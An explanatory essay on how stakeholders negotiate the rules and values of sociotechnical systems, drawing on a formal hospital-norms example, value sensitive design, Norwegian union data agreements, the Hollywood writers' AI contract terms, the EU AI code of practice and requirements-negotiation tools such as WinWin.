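# Negotiating the design, norms and values of sociotechnical systems

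## What a sociotechnical system is and what stakeholders negotiate in it

A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations who interact through technical components under a set of rules. Examples include a hospital with electronic patient records and a social media platform. The people such a system affects often disagree about how it should work because they rank values such as privacy, safety and security differently. They settle these disagreements through meetings, contracts, committees and sometimes courts. Computer scientists have tried to automate part of this work by writing the rules in machine-readable form and building programs that search for a set of rules every party will accept.

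*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital where three parties want different things from the rules on patient information. The hospital administration puts patient safety first and requires physicians to treat patients. The legal department puts privacy first and requires physicians not to disclose sensitive information without the patient's consent. A government agency puts national security first and wants its officers to be able to access patients' information.

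These requirements do not conflict at a routine appointment. In a medical emergency the first two do, because rules that restrict what physicians may tell one another about a patient can slow treatment. When a patient is involved in a national security case, the legal department's requirement conflicts with the agency's, because a physician must either hand over the file and break the first or withhold it and frustrate the second. Aydoğan and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from a direct contradiction between two rules, which software can often remove by letting one rule override the other. In the hospital, every candidate set of rules sacrifices some of one value to get more of another, and no further fact about the hospital determines how much to sacrifice.

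The word "sociotechnical" comes from the British coal industry. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that around 1949, researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London found miners at the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire working in self-regulating groups that swapped roles and shifts. Their output was high and they were rarely absent. Elsewhere in the same pit, mechanisation had brought one-man-one-task jobs and coercive supervision. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people organise the work around it, and in 1950 he proposed treating work organisations as socio-technical systems, whose results depend on how well the people and equipment fit each other.

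### The parties and the rules

*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) supplies most of the vocabulary computer scientists now use for such cases. A *stakeholder* is any person or organisation with an interest in how the system works or what its rules are. A *principal* is a stakeholder who also acts in the system and can be held accountable for those actions. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. A library is a stakeholder in how its visitors use their phones, although it does not make the calls.

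So a party can have a great deal at risk without being able to take part in the negotiation. In the hospital case, this is true of both patients and physicians. Patients' interests are considered only through the administration's concern for their safety and the legal department's concern for their privacy. Physicians are not among the three stakeholders either, even though two of the three requirements bind them.

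An *agent* here is software that acts for a principal, such as a program that answers requests for records on the hospital's behalf. It can go wrong by misapplying a sound instruction or by faithfully carrying out a bad one. Better engineering helps with the first failure but does little about the second, so Murukannaiah and colleagues want both social and technical controls on the system.

Those social controls are mostly *norms*. A norm here is an expectation that one party holds of another, and it always specifies who is accountable to whom. This is narrower than the everyday sense of a custom or a habit. Aydoğan and colleagues use three types, which they write in a compact formal notation. Under a commitment, for example, a physician is accountable to the hospital for treating patients. Under a prohibition, the physician must not disclose what patients have confided. An authorization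 is the least familiar type because it binds the party that grants it, whereas nobody can violate a bare permission. If the hospital authorizes an officer to read a record once the officer has presented a case, and the officer then cannot access it, the hospital has violated the norm.

Principals are autonomous, so they can break any norm. Software can make some violations difficult, but the main purpose of a norm is to establish who has to explain when something goes wrong.

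A *value* is something that people consider important and use to judge whether norms and outcomes are good or bad. A norm, which prescribes what people should do, can serve one value and damage another. For example, authorizing an officer to read a patient's record serves national security but damages privacy. How a stakeholder feels about the norm depends on the weight they give to each value. A stakeholder's job does not determine these weights. In the experiment that Aydoğan and colleagues ran with the same kind of hospital, the administration is the party that defends privacy.

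The system's *specification* is the set of norms that defines how it is supposed to work. Murukannaiah and colleagues also include the technical side, meaning the actions that the software and devices make possible. In their view, the system exists in what the principals and their agents do, not as a separate machine running alongside its members, and two hospitals with identical software but different norms are different systems.

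### How a system comes to embed a value

Stakeholders who negotiate a specification usually want the system itself to be private or safe. According to the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, a thing embodies a value such as safety when its designers designed it for that value and its proper use serves the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety from floods. A bread knife does not embody killing, although someone can kill with it, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being, because it does not serve that value even though its makers meant it to.

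The account distinguishes three kinds of value that people tend to confuse when they argue about technology. The *intended* value is what the designers aimed for, the *embodied* value is what the design delivers when people use it properly, and the *realised* value is what happens in practice. Suppose a hospital's record system closes every idle session after one minute to protect privacy, and the nurses on a busy ward respond by sharing one account that they keep active all day. The designers intended privacy, but the ward gets little of it. If the system would protect privacy with individual accounts, and the ward could work that way, the hospital should change how people use it. If no ward could work that way, the design is at fault and training will not help. Sometimes the designers never thought to include a value, and then they have to revise the intended values.

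Van de Poel's account asks for an examination of every kind of component, and he counts five:

- *Technical artefacts*, such as the record database and the bedside terminals.
- *Institutions*, by which he means the rules that people follow, from statutes to ward customs. A rule embodies a value if someone designed it for that value and general compliance serves it.
- *Human agents*. They have values and can build them into things, but they do not embody values, since nobody designed them.
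- *Artificial agents*, for which the reverse holds: they can embody values that designers give them, and they cannot embed values in anything else, because they lack intentions of their own.
- *Technical norms*, the rules in code that regulate artificial agents much as institutions regulate people. Designers can in principle write technical norms that an artificial agent always obeys, which no legislator can do with people.

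The artificial agents are the unstable part of the system because they adapt to what they encounter. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that machine learning can lead a system to "disembody" a value. For example, a program that once served privacy can stop doing so without anyone deciding on the change. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that this adaptability also makes AI systems more prone to unintended effects, and harder to control, than older sociotechnical systems. He suggests, among other things, building important values into the technical norms rather than only into the agents, and perhaps making some of those norms unchangeable.

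A system can embody a value even if many of its parts do not, as long as it serves the value because of the parts that people designed for that value. Negotiators can therefore change which values a system embodies by redesigning one or two components. This is useful because people rarely design a system such as a hospital as a whole. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best components to redesign, because they hold the other components together.

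The weak point of van de Poel's account is its condition that a system embodies a value only if its designers intended it to. A recommender system whose makers only wanted to serve their customers may steadily produce echo chambers, yet under this condition it does not embody disrespect for truth. Some critics would drop the condition. Van de Poel replies that a bread knife, like everything else, would then embody every misuse anyone could find for it, and that designers acquire a duty to design against a harm once it recurs systematically. This is a fair answer about what a technology embodies, but it does little for stakeholders who suffer the harm in the meantime. Other scholars object to the whole picture of inserting fixed values into artefacts. They argue that technology and society shape each other, and that the meaning of a word like "privacy" changes as people live with the system.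 Both objections suggest that parties negotiating a specification can settle the intended values on paper, but still need some way to find out which values the system realises.

### What is open to negotiation

The most basic thing stakeholders negotiate is what the system does. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a real session in which two experts in requirements engineering and a system's engineer discussed a system that handles patient data. They agreed to add two functions for when the system enters a state of partial tracking: anonymising the data it collects and changing how it transmits them. The session shows that a formal diagnosis of conflicting requirements can give people something concrete to negotiate about. It is weak evidence on whether the result suits patients or nurses, since none took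 part.

Stakeholders can compromise on access to data by negotiating separately who may see it, what they may see, and under which conditions. In the hospital case, the agency could agree that only one officer, rather than its whole staff, may see the data, or that it gets access only when it has presented a case.

The parties have to agree on who decides whether such conditions are met. A legal department that trusts the treating physician to judge whether a patient's state is an emergency may not trust the agency to judge whether a security case is genuine. The parties also have to settle who is responsible for failures. When a system outage keeps the agency from looking at records, the hospital is in violation if it authorized the access, but not if it merely permitted it. An agency with little bargaining power might well accept narrower access in return for the stronger guarantee that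 authorization provides.

Finally, the rules will need to change, particularly where an artificial agent keeps adapting, so it matters who may reopen them and on what evidence. A prohibition that the agency alone can have lifted next year is worth much less to the legal department than one that all three parties must agree to lift.

Stakeholders can also dispute how the negotiation is conducted. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that who participates, how they represent others, what information they disclose and what protocol they follow all affect whether people see the outcome as legitimate and fair. The paper also assumes limits that no agreement may cross, a "hard-ethics envelope", but leaves open how a system that negotiates while it runs could reliably stay within them.

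### Bargaining, deliberation and aggregation

People use "negotiation" loosely for several ways of turning many preferences into one set of rules. In *bargaining*, each party pursues its own interests and makes concessions in exchange for something. For example, the legal department might let an officer see certain records if the agency agrees to document every request. Neither party has to think better of the other's values.

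In *deliberation*, stakeholders try to persuade each other with reasons. An emergency physician might argue to the lawyers that an unconscious patient would want the next doctor to know about an allergy. If the lawyers are convinced, they no longer regard that disclosure as a loss, so accepting it is not a concession.

*Aggregation* needs no exchange between the parties. Each reports its preferences, and a procedure computes a result. For example, the three stakeholders rank five draft specifications, and the hospital adopts the one with the best average rank. This is fast and can handle thousands of people, but it moves part of the dispute into the choice of procedure. Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish an egalitarian system, which keeps the differences in satisfaction between stakeholders small, from a utilitarian one, which maximises total welfare even if it is distributed unevenly.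 The same preferences can lead to different rules under the two systems.

Actual processes mix all of these. Murukannaiah and colleagues and Aydoğan and colleagues both build on interest-based negotiation, which is bargaining with some deliberation. The parties look for the goals behind each other's demands. For example, an agency that demands every record may only need to know about a few suspects, which a narrow rule can allow.

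In the formal study of bargaining, an *offer* is a complete specification, or a change to one, that a party proposes for the others to accept. The *disagreement outcome* is what each party gets if they never agree. An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

Suppose the agency and the legal department have agreed on everything except the rule on government access, and each scores the possible rules from 0 to 10 by its own standards. The scores are invented, and a 6 from one party may not mean the same as a 6 from the other.

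| Rule on government access | Agency | Legal department |
|---|---|---|
| Any agency employee may read any record | 10 | 0 |
| One officer may read a patient's record in a documented security case | 7 | 6 |
| The same, but only after a ten-day wait | 4 | 6 |
| No access | 0 | 9 |
| No agreement: the agency seeks a court order each time | 3 | 5 |

The last row is the disagreement outcome, and neither party will accept a rule that is worse for it than that. The legal department will refuse the first rule, which leaves it worse off than the courts would, and the agency will refuse the fourth for the same reason. Both could accept the second or third. The ten-day wait is not Pareto-efficient, though, because dropping it helps the agency without hurting the legal department.

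Pareto efficiency is a poor guide to fairness. The first and fourth rules are Pareto-efficient too, since any move away from them hurts the party they favour. The floor depends on circumstances outside the negotiation. If parliament passed a law that gave the agency wide access by default, the agency's score for no agreement might rise to 8, and it would then reject the compromise it had previously welcomed.

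Whether the ten-day wait is Pareto-efficient also depends on whose scores the table includes. A patient could use those ten days to contest the request, so dropping the wait would make the patient worse off. If the table includes the patient's scores, the slower rule is Pareto-efficient.

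## How people negotiate over technology at work, in design projects and in public rule-making

The parties to a negotiation have to be settled before it can start, and how this happens depends on the setting. At work, unions and employers recognise each other, often with the backing of labour law. In a design project the designers choose whom to consult, and in public rule-making an authority chooses whom to admit. The settings also differ in what people can do if they are unhappy with the result. A union can strike, but someone interviewed by a designer has no similar way to force a change.

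### The Norwegian data agreements

In the late 1960s Norwegian factories were installing numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions. Local branches of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked the national union what the machines would mean for their members. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that the national union was as unsure as the branches. Its 1970 congress objected to systems in which "humans are treated as a mechanical and programmable production factor", and resolved that the union would do its own studies wherever management refused to cooperate.

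Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center, suggested that the union apply for public research money. The industry's employers tried to move the project to an institute they preferred, but the union held out, and work began in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls it the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers taking part.

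The project started as a fairly conventional study of planning and control systems. Nygaard soon noticed that the union representatives from the four participating factories saw little use for the reports. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined a result as an action by the union that gave members more influence over data processing. A report was useful only if it led to such an action. The researchers wrote a textbook for shop stewards (the representatives workers elect at each workplace), and the local branches then ran their own investigations. One branch, for example, evaluated a new control system, and another the plans for a production building.

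This preparation proved useful in 1974, when the company Viking-Askim wanted a new data system to control its tyre production. The local union asked Nygaard to help in its discussions with the employer. The resulting contract gave employees the right to information about data systems and to participation in their design, introduction and use. Elgsaas and Hegna describe it as the world's first data agreement. Less than a year later, the national federations of unions and employers, LO and N.A.F., agreed on a national framework. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then extended the idea to every enterprise and to all planning and control systems, whether or not they used computers. Under the Act, workers must be informed about these systems and trained in them, and they "shall take part in designing them". *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, a newspaper report from 1980, puts the share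 of Norwegian workplaces with technology agreements at 90 per cent. The figure comes from a seminar in New Zealand, so it is best read as a rough sign that the agreements were common.

Under LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), "no work stoppage or other labour dispute shall occur" while a collective agreement is in force. In return, employees got a procedure for settling disputes. Shop stewards and management negotiate first, within eight days of a written request, and then their organisations take over. If the two sides still disagree about what an existing agreement means or entitles them to, the Labour Court decides.

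The same document provides for extra shop stewards under the data agreement. It also obliges management and stewards at each firm to discuss which personal information the firm may record about its staff and how to keep and use it. This privacy negotiation is much like the one in the hospital, except that here the people in the records take part through representatives.

Management still made the final decisions about new technology, and workers could not veto them. But management had to put large investments and changes in production methods to a works council, a joint body of managers and employees, early enough for the council's opinion to influence the decision. The data agreements mostly gave workers an early chance to be heard and the knowledge to use it. That is a gain, since people can hardly bargain over a system they do not understand, but it is less than the phrase "a right to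 participate in design" may suggest.

### Hollywood writers and generative AI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates minimum pay and conditions for American screenwriters with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Their contract usually runs for three years. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, the guild was about to start negotiating a new one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

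The old contract expired in May 2023 without a replacement, and the writers went on strike. The Authors Guild (2023), which represents book authors, reports that the parties took nearly five months to reach a tentative deal and that AI and streaming payments were among the main disputes. The disagreement outcome hurt both sides because writers lost their pay and studios lost their supply of scripts.

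*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints Article 72 of the deal, which covers generative AI ("GAI"). In paragraph B, the companies agree that "because neither traditional AI nor GAI is a person", neither can be a writer, and that text produced by AI is not "literary material". This changes who counts as a writer, and therefore how the contract's other rules on pay and credit apply. The paragraph does not itself require, prohibit or authorize any action.

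The contract's worked examples show that, under this definition, a studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft but cannot use it to lower the writer's pay. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it. Under the ordinary rules, the studio might claim that it owes only the fee for a rewrite. Article 72 requires it to tell the writer that the text came from an AI system and to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement that applies when a writer starts from nothing. The AI text does not count as source material in determining credit. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, it owes the second writer the ordinary rewrite fee.

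The memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2023) published splits control over AI tools between writers and companies. A writer needs the company's consent to use generative AI. A company may not make a writer's job depend on using such a tool to produce written material, but it may require the writer to use a program that checks for plagiarism. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how they use and intend to use generative AI.

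The guild and the studios did not settle whether studios may use scripts to train AI systems. In paragraph F they acknowledge that the law is uncertain and that "each party is reserving all rights relating thereto". The guild could still argue that such training violates writers' rights, and the studios could still dispute it.

The next round was much calmer. Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026) reports that the parties reached a tentative deal on 4 April 2026, about three weeks after talks began. They kept the 2023 AI terms and added one paragraph on training, set out in the WGA's memorandum (2026). A company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a "public-facing commercially available GAI system" for creating new outputs. If the guild asks, the company must also meet to discuss the licence, "including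 remuneration, if any".

The duty applies only when the company receives compensation for the licence and the licensee is not an affiliate. Under this paragraph, a studio does not have to report training its own model on its writers' scripts, or licensing them for a tool the public cannot use. The company has promised to discuss payment but not to make any, so it is generous to describe the meeting, as TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* does, as a chance for the guild to negotiate compensation. According to TheWrap's unnamed sources, the studios refused to fix a price because none of them was about to launch such a licensing partnership. Another reason was that Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

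In the second round, the guild gained a right to know, much as the Norwegian unions had in 1974. The right will be useful if licensing becomes common before the contract ends in May 2030, because the guild would otherwise have to learn about the deals from the press. If the studios mainly train their own models, it will be of little use.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bargained over wages first and automation second. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024. It then agreed with the port employers on a wage rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides extended the old contract until mid-January so they could keep negotiating over automation. They reached a deal a week before that deadline. It lets employers introduce new technology, protects existing jobs, and keeps the union's safeguards against fully automated equipment.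 Settling wages first reopened the ports quickly but left both sides with less to trade when they turned to automation, the harder issue.

### Value sensitive design

Most people who live with a technology have no union to bargain over it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn at the University of Washington began to develop *value sensitive design*, a method for taking human values into account throughout a design project. It asks designers to consider both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. In the hospital, nurses and physicians are direct stakeholders of the record system, while a patient who never uses it is an indirect stakeholder.

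The designers then carry out three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and where these might conflict. If they decide that the record system should protect privacy, for example, they still have to define what privacy means on a ward and whether it covers the fact that someone is a patient at all. In an empirical investigation, they interview, survey or observe people to learn what they value and how they behave. In a technical investigation, they examine how existing technology supports or frustrates a value, or develop a design that supports it better. Designers go back and forth between the three because interviews can reveal a stakeholder nobody had considered and a prototype can create a new conflict.

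Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten applied the method to cookies in web browsers around 2000. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, and many people at the time did not know that their browser was accepting them. The conceptual part of the project defined informed consent. Being informed requires receiving and understanding the relevant information, and consent requires competence to decide, a voluntary decision and a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

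The team used this account to examine how the main browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved in some ways, such as giving users more options to refuse cookies. But they still gave users little information about how a particular cookie might help or harm them, and accepted all cookies by default.

Asking permission for every cookie serves informed consent badly in practice, because people who want to read a page will click on anything that makes the question go away. Informed consent conflicted with browsing without interruption. The researchers addressed this conflict with a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed cookies as websites set them. Users could notice the cookies in their peripheral vision and look into them when they cared to, without having to stop browsing.

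Value conflicts often become design choices in this way. Designers treat the conflict as a consequence of one mechanism, here the pop-up question, and look for another that gives up less of either value. This does not always work. In the hospital, a better screen layout cannot reconcile a physician's duty to withhold a file with an agency's demand to read it. And although the sidebar eased the conflict for users, it did not reconcile their interests with those of advertisers, indirect stakeholders who wanted people to accept cookies without much thought.

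When several designs remain, designers can use a method called *value dams and flows*. They first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes, then favour those that many stakeholders like. Suppose a hospital is choosing how staff should unlock a terminal. If most nurses like face recognition but a few find it intolerable, the designers drop it and may settle on a badge that most people like well enough. A small group with strong objections therefore has something close to a veto, but the designers decide how small the group can be and how strongly it must object.

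The main difference from collective bargaining is that stakeholders in a design project do not normally trade with each other. The designers make the trades for them, exchanging one feature for another within a budget. If the stakeholders cannot agree, whoever is paying for the product decides. The result is a prototype or a list of requirements, which the people consulted usually cannot enforce.

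Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues also criticise the method, arguing that designers who arrive with a list of values may overlook those that matter to the people they are designing for. Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that defining a value as whatever people consider important blurs the line between moral values and mere preferences. Under that definition, a procedure that computes a compromise may trade a patient's claim to confidentiality against a nurse's wish for fewer clicks without anyone having decided that it should.

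### Drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes broad duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Every provider needs a policy for complying with copyright law, for instance, and providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 56 leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. Signing a code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same duties but must demonstrate compliance another way.

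In the summer of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office invited applications to take part in discussions of a code. Nearly a thousand participants joined, including model providers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They met in four working groups from the end of September. Independent experts, whom the AI Office had appointed to chair the groups, drafted the code and revised it in response to written comments and discussions. The participants did not vote on the text. They deliberated, and the chairs then carried out a kind of informal aggregation by judging how much weight each comment deserved.

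Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs had understandable reasons to hold the workshops, because the providers knew what was technically feasible and a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it. But that knowledge and the ability to refuse also gave the providers influence that a novelist or a privacy campaigner did not have.

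The chairs issued three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The first draft was partly an outline with questions to the participants, and later versions were more definite. The most contested change was to the list of systemic risks that providers must assess. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination in this list, but the chairs moved it in the third draft to a list of further risks for providers to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final code requires providers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion about which ones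 to pursue.

The final text has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Organisations of authors, publishers and musicians complained that the copyright chapter did too little for them.

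If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself. A provider that disliked a draft therefore had to compare it with whatever rules the Commission might write, which nobody could know in advance. These unknown rules are harder to put in a table than the agency's court order in the hospital example, where the parties had some idea of what the court would do.

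### What a formal model would have to capture

Parties to these negotiations seldom judged clauses one at a time. The AI paragraph is one of 30 items in the writers' 2026 agreement, and outsiders cannot tell what was traded for it. The guild estimates in its own summary (WGA, 2026) that the companies will pay an additional $280 million into the writers' health fund. The studios obtained a fourth contract year. The employers also asked the actors' union for a fourth year, and according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile.

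An example with invented numbers shows why *linked issues* matter. Suppose notice of AI licences is worth 2 points to the guild and −1 to the studios, while a fourth year is worth 3 points to the studios and −1 to the guild. If the parties vote on each clause separately, the studios reject the first and the guild rejects the second. As a package, the two clauses leave the guild 1 point better off and the studios 2. This assumes that the value of one clause does not depend on the other, which is doubtful here. A fourth year makes a weak AI clause worse for the writers because they are bound by it for longer.

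Some terms also depend on decisions by people outside the negotiation. The studios' larger health contributions depended on the health fund's trustees changing its benefits and moving $25 million from another account. The studios also promised to keep funding a programme that audits payments to writers, actors and directors, but only if all three unions renewed their own contributions.

*Changing coalitions* are a problem for any model that gives each party one fixed set of preferences. In early July 2025, for example, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. About a week later, Mistral announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These positions were consistent, because a company can want fewer rules and still prefer the code to its alternatives,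 but they put Mistral on a different side in each dispute.

A union is also a coalition, and treating it as one party with a single set of weights on its values would miss the conflicts inside it. The writers ratified the 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract raises the yearly earnings that a writer needs for health coverage from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027, so a writer earning $50,000 may lose her insurance under the same deal that rescued the health fund. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reports that the leaders of the guild's committee of Black writers voted against the contract, arguing that it would hurt more writers than it helped. The guild's western branch was also the employer in a dispute over AI. Its staff had been on strike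 for two months, with AI protections among their demands, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026).

Deliberate vagueness may be the hardest feature to formalise, because computer scientists tend to treat it as a defect. Many formal systems permit whatever no norm forbids. Under that rule, the 2023 contract would allow studios to train AI on scripts, an interpretation the parties took care to prevent by reserving their rights. The law firm Perkins Coie reads the contract as leaving the matter unaddressed, which was probably the only way to settle the rest of the article. Neither side had to concede a legal question that a court might later decide in its favour. Software that required a definite answer could have prolonged the strike. A faithful specification would need to mark the question as open and record who may raise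 it again and where.

Finally, two norms of the same form can differ greatly in *enforcement*. A writer can easily tell whether a studio has ordered her to use ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT produced a draft she was given, so enforcing the studio's commitment to disclose this depends heavily on the studio's honesty. In *Know Your Rights*, its guide to the AI terms, the WGA asks members to contact it if they encounter AI in their work.

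It also matters who can bring a complaint and when penalties can begin. Under the Norwegian agreement of 1978, only the two national federations could take a dispute about its interpretation to the Labour Court, so a shop steward first had to convince LO, the union federation. The AI Act, as adopted, gave the Commission no power to fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. Parties comparing draft norms would want to know these details before deciding how much to give up for them, but a norm that lists only who owes what to whom leaves them out.

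## Turning stakeholders' requirements into norms a computer can process

The studios and the writers' guild had lawyers to turn their demands into clauses. In most software projects, people state their wishes in a sentence or two, such as "records should be private", and nobody can check a system against such a statement. Someone has to work out what each wish requires, whether it conflicts with other people's wishes, and who must do what to fulfil it.

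### Negotiating requirements with WinWin

In the early 1990s Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, began to treat this work as a negotiation. In *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994) complained that the usual methods involved developers, customers and users but often left out others, such as the people who maintain or test the software and sometimes the general public.

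Boehm also had a practical motive. In *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (2000), he recalls managing a $100 million US defence research programme through monthly meetings of contractors, researchers and representatives of the armed forces. The participants reached an agreement at each meeting but reinterpreted it after they went home, and they needed six months to arrive at a shared plan.

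His answer was WinWin, a negotiation method with software to support it. Participants record four kinds of item:

- A *win condition* is something a stakeholder wants from the project.
- An *issue* is a conflict between win conditions, or a risk that one of them raises.
- An *option* is a possible way to resolve an issue.
- An *agreement* is a win condition or an option that everyone has accepted.

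A win condition that nobody objects to becomes an agreement at once. Otherwise someone records an issue, and the group proposes options until everyone accepts one. In *The WinWin Approach*, Boehm and Kitapci give the example of a new timesheet system at USC. Some people wanted employees to swipe a card, which would make it harder to clock in for a colleague. The administrator objected that card readers would require extra hardware on a limited budget. The group agreed to build a web page first and leave card readers for a later version.

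The negotiation stops when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open. It also stops if the stakeholders conclude that an issue has no solution and abandon the project, which is cheaper before they build the system than afterwards.

A program can apply this stopping rule by following the links between items. It can't tell whether an agreement actually fulfils a stakeholder's win condition, because both are written in ordinary sentences. The rule also covers only the win conditions that somebody has entered. If nobody enters a patient's wish for confidentiality, a hospital project can satisfy the rule without addressing that wish.

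By 2000, teams at USC and Columbia University had used WinWin in more than 100 negotiations with real clients. USC librarians, for example, negotiated with student teams over digital archives that the students then built. In the first year, the librarians wanted to redo the negotiations once they saw the prototypes, and the following year's teams built prototypes while still negotiating. People often can't say what they want from a system until they have seen one, so an agreement on paper may not last even if everyone made it sincerely.

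The first year's clients liked five of the six finished applications, but only one went into service, the only one with the money, staff and facilities to keep it running. According to Boehm, 7 of 19 applications came into use over the first three years. The negotiators had agreed on what to build without getting anyone to commit to maintaining it. USC later agreed to finish only applications that the library could sustain.

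Companies and government agencies also tried the software but did not adopt it for regular work. They complained that its rules were too strict. When the group put an agreement to a vote, the program locked every item connected to it, and anyone correcting a typo had to deactivate the locked items and copy their contents into new ones. The next version, EasyWinWin, relaxed these rules and gave a human moderator more to do. For instance, stakeholders rate each win condition for importance and ease, and where their ratings diverge, the moderator asks why someone might give a high or low score. This often reveals that people had understood the same sentence differently.

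Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed WinWin, and much of it measures how much participants produce. Boehm and Kitapci report that a group of ten or more stakeholders typically produces over 300 ideas, 100 win conditions and 100 agreements. This shows that the method gets people to write a lot down, but it does not make the outcome predictable. Egyed and Boehm (1999), in *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, studied 23 three-person teams negotiating over a hypothetical library system and 14 six-person teams negotiating over real ones. Results were even harder to repeat in the real projects, perhaps partly because the teams were larger. *Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools*, which presents a successor modelled on Facebook, acknowledges that non-technical stakeholders continued to struggle with later versions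 of the WinWin tool.

Boehm and Kitapci also concede that a WinWin negotiation does not usually produce a complete, consistent and testable specification. Enthusiastic stakeholders may agree to something like "anytime, anywhere" service, which no system can deliver.

### Why goals are not enough

An agreement can be stated more precisely as a goal, meaning a condition that the system should bring about or maintain. Goals work well when one organisation controls all the parts, because its engineers can divide a goal among the components and test each component. They work less well when the parties are autonomous, because a goal such as "patients' records stay confidential" does not specify who must keep the records confidential, who can complain if they leak, or why a government agency with a different goal should care.

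Tropos, a well-known software design method, describes a system through the goals of the people and organisations in it. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, instead describes the system through the norms between them. A party's goals affect which norms it accepts and how it acts under them, but the other parties do not need to know or share those goals. For example, a hospital can rely on a laboratory's promise to return results within a day, whether the laboratory cares about patients or only about its fee.

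In 2014 Amit Chopra and colleagues based a requirements method, Protos, on the same idea. It works with three sets: the stakeholders' requirements, a specification made up of commitments between the parties, and assumptions about the world. Each refinement adds commitments or assumptions and removes the requirements they satisfy. The process ends when no requirements are left.

Suppose a hospital requires its emergency physicians to know about patients' allergies. The designers could have family doctors commit to sending an allergy list whenever the hospital asks. They would also have to assume that the hospital can find out who a patient's family doctor is, and that the allergy list is up to date. The designers then cross the requirement off their own list, but keep the assumptions on record as things that nobody has promised. If out-of-date allergy lists are common, the designers can replace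 the second assumption with another commitment.

The method expresses requirements in a form that autonomous parties can use, but someone still has to choose the commitments. Aydoğan and colleagues criticise such approaches for designing the system from a central point of view, without automated support for resolving conflicts between the parties' preferences.

### The form and life cycle of a norm

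Aydoğan and colleagues write a norm as `t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)`, where `t` is the type: `c` for a commitment, `p` for a prohibition or `a` for an authorization. The subject and object are the two parties. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must do, must not do or may do. An antecedent of `true` means the norm applies unconditionally.

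The three hospital requirements, with the names slightly shortened, look like this:

| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Administration | `c(physician, hospital, true, treat)` |
| Legal department | `p(physician, hospital, true, disclose_information)` |
| Government agency | `a(officer, hospital, case, access_information)` |

The translation has changed two of the requirements. The legal department asked that physicians not disclose information without the patient's consent, but the norm prohibits disclosure even with consent. A closer translation would use `not consent` as the antecedent. The agency asked for access without mentioning a condition, but the norm gives it access only after it has presented a case. Stakeholders who approve a plain-language summary may therefore agree to something different from what the computer will process.

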